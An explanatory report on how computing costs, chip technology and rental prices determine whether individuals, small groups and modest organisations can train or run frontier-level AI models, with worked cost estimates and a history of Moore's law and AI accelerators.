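# Falling compute costs and small actors' access to frontier AI capabilities

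## What computing power costs and who counts as a small actor

Computing has been getting cheaper for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. The usual name for this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, the cost per transistor fell as that number rose. Cloud rental has widened access further, because companies that own data centres rent out their machines by the hour. A student can rent hardware for an afternoon that they could never buy.

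Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusually sensitive to the cost of computation, because developers make models more capable in large part by using more of it. Cheaper computation brings older models within reach of more people. Meanwhile, frontier developers, those who build the most capable models at a given date, buy more computation every year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the field, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Whether people of modest means are catching up or falling behind depends on which of these trends one measures, and on whether they need to build the model themselves. The same question applies to some attacks on computer systems that don't involve AI, such as guessing passwords by brute force. Governments care about the answer because they can supervise a few companies far more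 easily than millions of people.

### FLOP, peak speed and utilisation

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

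The H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia has sold to data centres since 2022, is a convenient yardstick. The NVIDIA datasheet lists a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that figure applies only "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips over zeros in the data. Ordinary arithmetic runs at half that speed, or about 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) FLOP/s. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a peak speed means little without the number format.

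Real workloads fall short of the peak because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines utilisation as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the peak FLOP/s of all the chips in the run. A common rule of thumb, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats, is to aim for more than 40% utilisation in training.

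Measured values vary widely around that. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56%. That left little room for improvement, since the paper cites an estimate that even a bare matrix multiplication reaches at most about 795 trillion on that chip. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a much lower 18–21% on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Beam uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy and probably accounts for some of the gap.

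### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training sets them. The model reads text in pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), a program scores its guess at each next token, and then adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the guess. The computation this takes is close to

FLOP needed ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token the model processes, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find the adjustments takes about twice as much computation, which makes the other 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a term that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, but the short rule is accurate enough for rough estimates. Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, describes five Romanian language models that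 a physics institute near Bucharest trained from scratch. They have 11.4 billion parameters in total, and each was trained on 131 billion tokens. The rule gives 8.98 × 10²¹ FLOP for all five, close to the 9.06 × 10²¹ that Rotaru reports.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, usually to teach it a task or a style of answering. It can require very little computation. In *LLMQ* (2025), a project on training with consumer hardware, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems took about 30 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules, whoever modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold.

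Large developers now do much more than this after the main run. Reflection AI followed Beam's initial training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on about 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour). So "adapting a model" can mean anything from half an hour on a gaming card to a project that only a well-funded company could attempt. The 6-times rule, applied to the initial training alone, leaves out the most expensive kinds of adaptation.

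Inference means running the finished model to get answers. It needs no backward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, but it leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. To produce one token, the chip has to fetch every parameter it needs from memory, and an H100 fetches 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, that allows about 3.4 trillion FLOP/s on a chip capable of a thousand trillion, or a third of one per cent. Handling many requests together, called batching, helps a lot because a single fetch then serves all of them. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports utilisation of 0.1–0.3% on an H100 for models that took requests one after another, and 3–10% once the system batched them. Someone running a private copy of a model usually can't fill batches the way a company with thousands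 of customers can, and so pays more per answer.

### The cost of a run

With these quantities in hand, the computing cost of a training run is

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the useful work one GPU does in an hour gives the number of GPU-hours it needs. Epoch AI gives 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model of 2024. An H100 at 40% utilisation does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of that size needs about 694,000 GPU-hours, or some 320 H100s for three months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 in March 2026. At that price, the run costs about $1.6 million.

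That estimate depends on utilization and the rental price. The same run costs $1.2 million at the 56% utilization in *Deep Ignorance* and $3.3 million at 20%, which is roughly what Reflection AI measured. SemiAnalysis put the contract rate at $1.70 as recently as October 2025, but by October 2026 H100 rents were 35% above their January level, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The $2.35 used here is therefore, if anything, low.

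Different forces act on each term:

- Better methods and better data reduce the FLOP needed. The name for this is algorithmic efficiency.
- Chip technology raises peak FLOP/s, through smaller transistors and through circuits built specially for machine learning.
- Utilisation depends on how well engineers split the work across many chips, and on how fast the links between those chips are.
- The price of a GPU-hour follows chip prices and the rental market, and it can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with technology.

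Because the terms multiply, a change in one can cancel a change in another. A developer who found a way to do the run with 28% less computation would offset the rise in rent from $1.70 to $2.35. Long-run charts of hardware progress usually plot price-performance, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* defines as peak FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. This measure leaves out electricity, utilisation and rents.

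The identity also leaves out most costs outside the final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that failed attempts, experiments and other development work bring total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. This would raise the cost of the $1.6 million example to about $2 million to $6.5 million before salaries. In the four large models they studied closely, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost. Small actors can avoid some of these costs by copying published recipes and working unpaid, but it is hard to say how much.

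The cost also depends on whether a developer owns its hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but that the machines cost $800 million to buy. A small actor can avoid the purchase price by renting.

### Three sizes of small actor

A small actor here means an individual who can spend up to about $10,000 on one project, a small group that can spend up to about $1 million, or a modest organisation that can spend up to about $100 million. The last counts as small only in comparison with a frontier developer. An actor that spends its whole budget on one training run at the prices above can buy the following.

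| Actor | Budget | H100-hours | Training FLOP | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | 4,300 | 6 × 10²¹ | about six times GPT-2 |
| Small group | $1 million | 430,000 | 6 × 10²³ | a little over half of DeepSeek-V2 |
| Modest organisation | $100 million | 43 million | 6 × 10²⁵ | about the size of GPT-4.5 |

The comparison with GPT-2 (2019) puts its training compute at about 10²¹ FLOP, based on a remark in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to repeat that training a million times. The figures for the other two models come from Epoch AI. Rotaru's five Romanian models took 5,682 H100-hours, which would have cost about $13,400 to rent. That is just over the individual's limit, though the largest model alone would have fitted within it.

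According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), the EU's AI rules treat a language model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and presume that it poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula, these amounts of compute cost about $160,000 and $16 million, so a small group can afford to cross the lower threshold and a modest organisation can afford to cross the upper one.

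The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still the highest figure in Epoch AI's summary as of September 2026. That is about 8 times what the modest organisation can buy, 800 times the small group's share and 80,000 times the individual's. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The formula with its 40% utilisation gives about $815 million, because Epoch AI's numbers imply a utilisation nearer 56% and a lower rental price. Agreement within a factor of two is about as much as one can expect when the estimate is based on a company's vague public statements.

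Figures for other leading models are even less certain. Developers often don't publish a model's size or the length of its training, so Epoch AI estimates the computation from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose true figure it knows, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives no figure for some models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3. The largest training run as of late 2026 may well have used more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

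### Three routes to a capability

All of this concerns actors who train a model themselves, and many don't need to. They can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run or fine-tune it on hardware they own or rent. They can also pay for access to a model that stays on its owner's machines. In Rotaru's project, the institute trained its own models and also ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on local machines to write practice conversations for them, so it didn't depend on commercial providers' terms of service.

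Beam is far more expensive to train than to run. By the formula, its initial training, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost about $5.5 million on H100s. The reinforcement learning would add about $17 million at the H100's hourly rate, which is surely too low for the newer chip it used. No small group could pay that, but Reflection AI released the parameters. At one byte each, all 501 billion fit into the memory of a server with eight H100s. Such a server rents for about $19 an hour at the contract rate, so an individual's $10,000 would keep a copy running for three weeks. The downloader doesn't pay for the training, so the first term of the cost identity drops out of their budget.

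Actors who download models depend on what others choose to release, and when. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model's cyber capabilities 6–7 months behind the closed frontier. Actors in every tier face the same lag, though those with larger budgets can run more copies and pay for more ambitious fine-tuning.

Buying access to a hosted model has the lowest entry price and usually provides the newest models. SemiAnalysis reports paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own heavy use of AI tools in early 2026. At that rate, $10,000 buys two billion tokens. An actor's budget limits how much it can use a model but hardly affects which models it can use. The seller's decisions matter more, because it chooses its customers, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and can close an account. Some buyers also have their own constraints, such as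 the public administrations Rotaru discusses, whose citizens' data must stay in the country.

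## Moore's law and why it slowed

For about forty years, chips became faster and cheaper mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up processors. Smaller transistors fit more densely, switch faster and use less energy, and each one used to cost less. People call all of these trends Moore's law, which caused no confusion while they improved together. Since the mid-2000s, they have diverged. Density still rises, but more slowly, clock speeds have barely moved, and analysts disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper.

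Moore started from cost. In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he recalls that before he wrote his 1965 article, the "minimum cost per component point had been coming down quickly". A chip with very few components wastes the fixed cost of packaging it, and a chip with very many is likely to contain a defect, so at any time a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, Moore found that this number was doubling roughly every year. He later revised the doubling time to two years.

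### Dennard scaling

According to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, each new generation of manufacturing in the early decades cut a transistor's length and width by about 30%. This roughly halved its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many transistors fitted on a chip, and the cost per transistor fell by 20–30% a year. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out how shrinking transistors affects their speed and power when the supply voltage also falls to 0.7 of its old value.

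- The capacitance, which is the charge a transistor takes up per volt, falls to 0.7.
- The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34.
- The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
- Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses 0.34 × 1.4, or about half as much.

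Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, give off the same heat from the same area. Manufacturers could therefore double the number of transistors and raise the clock speed by 40% without making the chip harder to cool, and existing programs ran faster without changes.

All of this depends on lowering the voltage, which leakage prevented. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. To stay fast on a lower supply voltage, it needs a lower threshold, but that lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. At room temperature, even in an ideal transistor, this current grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures showing that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power when transistor features measured 1 micrometre to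 about 10% at 100 nanometres (nm). In the early 2000s, the industry predicted in its own roadmap that leakage would soon use more power than computing.

That didn't happen, partly because manufacturers stopped cutting the voltage, which is still about 0.7 volts. They also redesigned the transistor in the 2010s so that the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current better. Ho and colleagues estimate that 80 billion older transistors, the number in an H100, would leak 520 watts, while the same number of fin-shaped ones would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

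Dennard's calculation changes when voltage is fixed. The energy per switch then falls only to 0.7 times its previous value with each generation, so a chip with twice the transistors gives off 1.4 times the heat at the same clock speed, and twice the heat if the clock also runs 1.4 times faster. Designers therefore kept clock speeds roughly constant. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, slower than the fastest desktop processors of the mid-2000s. Computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and have since doubled about every 2.7 years.

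Designers used the extra transistors to add more cores, which compute in parallel. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) analyses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of cores alone accounts for 94% of the variation in their performance (on a logarithmic scale), and clock speed alone for 48%. But more cores only help programs whose work can be divided into many parts that run at the same time. Neural networks divide very well because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Password guessing does too, because each guess can be checked independently.

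### Slower gains in density

Transistor density has held up better than speed, but it no longer doubles every two years. Koomey (2026) concludes in *What's next for computing?* that Moore's law is "definitely slowing", based on the transistor counts of ordinary processors up to 2025 in a new database built with colleagues at MIT. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, claims only that its newest process, 2 nm, is more than 1.15 times as dense as its 3 nm process.

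The names of these processes are a poor guide to size. According to Ho and colleagues, transistor gates in the 3 nm generation sit about 48 nm apart, and a 2022 industry roadmap expected that distance to shrink only to 38 nm by 2037. The numbers in the names will keep getting smaller anyway. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the Belgian research institute imec plans to stack transistors on top of each other from the "0.7 nm" generation on. Stacking fits more transistors into each square millimetre without making any of them smaller, but it takes more manufacturing steps.

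### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that transistors had stopped getting cheaper at the 28 nm generation, which TSMC had begun to mass-produce in 2012. At an industry conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google supported that claim with a chart of the cost of 100 million logic gates. Or-Bach quotes Shah's conclusion that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same chart as showing an increase in cost. Both men have some professional stake in the claim. Or-Bach's company develops ways of stacking circuits and Shah heads chip packaging at Google, and both kinds of work matter more once shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper.

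Chip makers disagree about whether Moore's law is dead. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has repeatedly declared it dead since 2017, though some accuse him of making excuses for the price of his graphics cards. Sims reports in *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* that the heads of AMD and Intel accept that it has slowed but expect further gains from techniques such as 3D packaging. At the conference where Shah spoke, Intel (2023) announced stacked transistors as the "continuation and evolution of Moore's Law". AMD's and Intel's claims are about performance, efficiency and density, so they could be true even if Shah is right about the cost of a transistor.

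Prices of wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once, provide a rough check on trends in cost per transistor. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured TSMC prices of $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer in 2004 and $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014. If each of the three full generations in that decade doubled density, the cost per transistor fell by about four-fifths. The same list then shows much steeper increases in wafer prices, to $16,000 for 5 nm, $18,000–20,000 for 3 nm and about $30,000 for 2 nm.

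The change in cost per transistor from one generation to the next is

(1 + rise in wafer price) ÷ (1 + gain in density) − 1,

assuming that the same share of chips on the wafer work. For the step from 3 nm to 2 nm, Live in the Future, a technology newsletter, puts the gain in density at 15–23%. With a price rise of 50%, the cost per transistor goes up by 22% (1.50 ÷ 1.23) to 30% (1.50 ÷ 1.15). But the price rise is itself in doubt. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) passes on a claim from supply-chain sources that 3 nm wafers already sell for $25,000–27,000.

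| 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Price rise | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $30,000 | 67% | +36% to +45% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% | +22% to +30% |
| $25,000–27,000 | about $30,000 | 10–20% | −11% to +4% |

So the press estimates don't even settle whether the cost rose or fell. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, has perhaps the best-founded view, because his firm TechInsights works backwards from TSMC's accounts. He put the volume price of a 3 nm wafer thousands of dollars below $20,000 and expected 2 nm to come in under $30,000. His 3 nm estimate is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figure from only eight months later. TSMC responded to price rumours in September 2026 by saying that it doesn't comment on prices (NOWnews, *iPhone明年恐又漲？*). The public summary of TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) confirms that TSMC raises prices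 every year, but gives no amounts.

If the $20,000 figure dates from 2022, as in the Tom's Hardware list, three years of 4% inflation reduce the 22–30% rise to 8–16% in real terms. "Roughly flat, perhaps somewhat up" seems a fair summary. Even the most favourable row of the table, an 11% fall over a generation, is much smaller than the 20–30% annual falls of the early decades.

Prices look likely to rise for buyers in the near future. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the increase for advanced wafers at 5–10% in 2027, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that chip designers who use TSMC and other contract manufacturers should expect increases of 10% to more than 20%. Further out, Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* models the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip as rising from about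 $5.40 in the 5 nm generation to roughly $11 at 1.6 nm. The firm is more confident in the direction than in the exact figures.

The wafer makes up a small part of what people pay to buy or rent AI chips. TSMC makes the H100 on a variant of its 5 nm process, and about 63 chips of that size (814 mm²) fit on a wafer. At $16,000 a wafer, the silicon costs about $250 per chip before accounting for defects. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023. Memory, packaging, testing and above all the seller's margin make up the rest, so a 30% rise in cost per transistor would barely change the price. But buyers no longer benefit from the steady fall in cost per transistor that used to make each generation of chips cheaper without any company giving up margin.

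### The limits ahead

Chip designers still move to the newest process because it saves energy. TSMC claims that its 2 nm process uses 30% less power than its 3 nm process. Physics also limits how far energy use can fall. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate today takes at least 30,000 times as much energy.

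Conventional chips will never get close to that floor. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient digital chips can become if they are made with CMOS, the standard transistor technology, in which nearly all the energy of each switch ends up as heat. For every floating-point operation, they add the energy to switch the transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them. The switching energy needs to be 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum for the chip to work reliably. The wires' capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in fifteen years. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, since the energy is proportional to the voltage squared, but leakage again limits how far the voltage can fall.

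The central estimate is that efficiency can improve about 207-fold over the H100, but the limit could be anywhere from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

This also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price, so the cost of computing would fall about elevenfold if chips were free. Multiplying that by the 207-fold gain in efficiency gives a total reduction of around 2,300-fold, assuming constant electricity prices and the same number format. Frontier training runs have been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate they grow 2,300-fold in under five years. If that growth continues, a small actor won't reach the frontier by waiting for cheaper conventional chips, though the wait would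 bring today's large runs within reach of much smaller budgets.

Moving data is a more immediate obstacle than Landauer's limit. ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier, gives doubling times of 2.3 years for the computing speed of machine-learning chips and 4.1 years for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. At those rates, computing speed grows about 20-fold in ten years while bandwidth grows only about 5-fold, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory also takes as much energy as about 500 operations on such numbers, by Ho and colleagues' figures. The small, fast memory on the chip itself, which avoids many of these fetches, has not shrunk since the 5 nm generation, according to Or-Bach.

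Recent chips have somewhat narrowed the gap between computing and memory performance. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GPU memory bandwidth increases two- to threefold per generation, although the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved. Epoch AI's *Publications* list a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. AI chipmakers can evidently ease the memory bottleneck when customers pay for it, but the memory they use rose sharply in price in early 2026.

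### A forecast from 2022

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu predicted when GPU progress would stop by extending past trends in their data on transistor size and number of cores until each hit a limit. They predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2030, at between 0.7 and 3 nm, and that designers would run out of ways to make cores from fewer transistors around 2033. They expected GPU performance to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

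It is too early to judge Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's forecast, because the window it predicted hasn't opened yet. By the forecast's own measure, the H100 falls just short of the predicted ceiling, since Nvidia lists it at 67 trillion (0.67 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s. The forecast's assumptions have held up less well. It used the name of the manufacturing process as a proxy for transistor size, but on imec's roadmap the names fall well below the forecast's 0.7 nm boundary while the real dimensions stay far above it. It also left out three-dimensional designs, which are now the industry's main plan for raising density. The meaning of "a GPU" has changed too, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large chips in one package.

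The forecast deliberately excludes tensor cores, which is its biggest omission. These circuits only multiply matrices, and they now perform most of the computation in AI. They give the H100 its 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, almost 15 times its 32-bit figure and already at the top of the range where the forecasters expected ordinary GPU performance to stop improving. The forecast also omits price. In the online discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, the forecasters explain that they wanted to predict performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

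## How specialised chips kept performance per dollar rising

Transistors have hardly become cheaper since the early 2010s, but a dollar spent on AI hardware still buys more computation every few years. Most of the gain comes from chips that use their transistors better for multiplying matrices. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) reports that the company's data-centre GPUs became about a thousand times faster at inference between 2012 and 2023. He attributes a factor of about 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do more arithmetic at once, 2 to sparsity and only 2.5 to better manufacturing, the part that Moore's law covers. Sparsity helps only when the data has zeros in the right places, so 500 is a fairer total for ordinary work. These speedups are also per chip, and the chips became more expensive, so performance per dollar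 rose by less.

### Matrix units

A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. By Dally's figures, one CPU instruction uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while adding two 16-bit numbers uses 0.032. GPUs have less overhead, but fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs still uses about 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. Tensor cores multiply two small matrices with one instruction, so the arithmetic uses 110 picojoules while the overhead stays at 30. The overhead therefore falls from twenty times the energy of the arithmetic to about a quarter of it.

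Google went further with its tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip built only for neural networks. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe the first version, which Google had used since 2015. The project began after a projection that three minutes of voice search per person per day would force Google to double its data centres. Most of the chip's arithmetic happens in a grid of 256 × 256 cells that engineers call a systolic array:

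1. The chip loads one model parameter into each cell, where it stays for a while.
2. Input numbers enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each tick of the clock.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its parameter, adds the result to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum down.
4. Finished sums leave at the bottom, 256 of them per tick once the grid is full.

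The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves a lot of energy because reading from a large memory uses more than the arithmetic does. With 65,536 cells, two operations per cell and 700 million clock cycles a second, the grid performs 92 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's tensor cores follow a similar scheme, according to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), except that both matrices move through the grid.

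On Google's own workloads, the TPU ran 15 to 30 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel server processor of the same period. Google was measuring its own product, and the K80 had no matrix unit. But the TPU and the K80 were both made on 28 nm processes, and Intel's chip was made on a newer 22 nm one, so better transistors can't explain the difference.

Designers can make this jump only once, because after tensor cores, removing all the remaining instruction overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy. The grids in the matrix units haven't grown much either. Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* lists the sixth-generation chip's matrix units as 256 × 256, the same size as in the first generation.

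### Shorter numbers

Multiplying two numbers by hand takes one small multiplication for every pair of digits, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. Multiplier circuits shrink in a similar way. Dally lists an area of 3,495 square micrometres for a 32-bit integer multiplier and 282 for an 8-bit one, about a twelfth as much. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Neural networks tolerate the rounding that shorter numbers require fairly well, because each output is a sum of many products and the errors partly cancel.

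Epoch AI finds that, on average across many chips, matrix units run 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers, as ordinary circuits do with 32-bit numbers. It also reports a 59-fold speed-up for the H100 at 8 bits, but the speeds in its table give a 30-fold speed-up. The larger figure probably includes sparsity.

The newest chips support 4-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit floating-point number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, every 16 numbers therefore share an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that NVFP4 arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the GB200 chip and six times as fast on the later GB300.

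To test the format, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4 bits and once in 8 bits. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse at coding, and its loss (the error in predicting the next token) ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Nvidia was cautious and kept 16% of the model's linear layers, which do most of the multiplying, in 16 bits, though training also stayed stable with fewer. When Nvidia put every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and rose sharply.

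*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports training two models on a trillion tokens each, using a combination of the best parts of several 4-bit methods. The first model's final loss was less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training, and the second's was less than 0.81% above. With all layers in 4 bits, though, training of the first model diverged after about 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better at the start, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a team with little money can't rely on a short trial to choose between them.

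Halving precision again, from 4 bits to 2, may not be worthwhile. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) estimates that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss. Even if 2-bit arithmetic ran four times as fast as 4-bit, the larger model would cancel the gain.

### Larger packages and faster memory

Epoch AI lists a 16-bit speed of 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Nvidia's B200 and 0.99 × 10¹⁵ for the H100. The B200 is a package of two Blackwell chips, so each chip is only about 11% faster than an H100. Manufacturers can join more chips to increase speed further, but every chip adds silicon, memory and heat. Performance per dollar improves only if the price rises by a smaller percentage than the speed.

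Nvidia's Blackwell chips raised performance per dollar because their price rose less than their speed. Epoch AI puts the GB200 at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. Since the GB200 is two and a half times as fast, this implies a price about 1.4 times as high. Nvidia could afford to limit the increase because silicon accounts for only a small part of the price. The gain therefore depended on Nvidia's pricing as well as its engineering.

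Faster memory can matter as much as faster arithmetic. Four of the six workloads in Jouppi and colleagues' study were limited by the speed of the TPU's memory, and the engineers calculated that using the K80's faster memory would have raised the TPU's lead to between 30 and 50 times. Memory can keep improving, but its capacity doubled only every four years across the 47 chips in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), and bandwidth grew about as slowly. Shorter numbers also help by reducing the amount of data that memory must supply. A 4-bit copy of a model is roughly a quarter of the size of a 16-bit copy, so inference limited by memory speed can run almost four times as fast on the same hardware.

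Dally thinks there is more to gain. An Nvidia test chip made on a 5 nm process reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with the 9 trillion 8-bit operations he gives for the H100. But the test chip was running at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where transistors switch slowly. A buyer would need more silicon to get the same speed, so costs wouldn't fall tenfold even if energy use did.

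### Two measurements of performance per dollar

Epoch AI has published two main estimates of how fast price-performance improves.

| | Earlier study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 470 GPUs released 2006–2021 | 24 AI chips sold 2023–2025 |
| Weighting | each model counts once | by spending in each quarter |
| Measure of speed | 32-bit FLOP/s | bit-operations per second |
| Doubling time | 2.46 years | 1.7 years |
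| Uncertainty | 2.24–2.72 years (95%) | 1.4–2.3 years (90%) |

In the earlier study, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU on the market in each month. Epoch AI preferred about 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time, because the faster improvement in researchers' GPUs may have come from researchers moving to better GPUs as their budgets grew.

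The two studies count speed differently, so the 2026 estimate of 1.7 years, or 49% a year, does not necessarily show an acceleration. The 2026 study counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A trillion 16-bit operations and two trillion 8-bit operations both count as 16 trillion, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of its numbers does not raise the total. Gains from matrix units count in full. The 32-bit measure leaves out both improvements, since matrix units work on shorter numbers. According to Epoch AI, matrix units and short formats together account for about half of the improvement in speed since they were introduced.

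The choice of performance measure matters a lot when comparing chips several generations apart. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the launch price of the P100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times as many bit-operations per second, so its performance per dollar is 37 times as high. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's table lists 9.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the P100 and 8 × 10¹³ for the GB300's generation, which is less than nine times as fast. By that measure, performance per dollar rose only about 1.6-fold in nine years.

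The 200-fold figure also appears to depend on the GB300's 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, the same calculation gives about 130 times the performance, or 24 times per dollar. The GB200 and GB300 are equally fast at 16 bits, although Epoch AI rates the GB300 about a third better per dollar. A developer who doesn't trust 4-bit training gets no extra arithmetic speed for the GB300's higher price.

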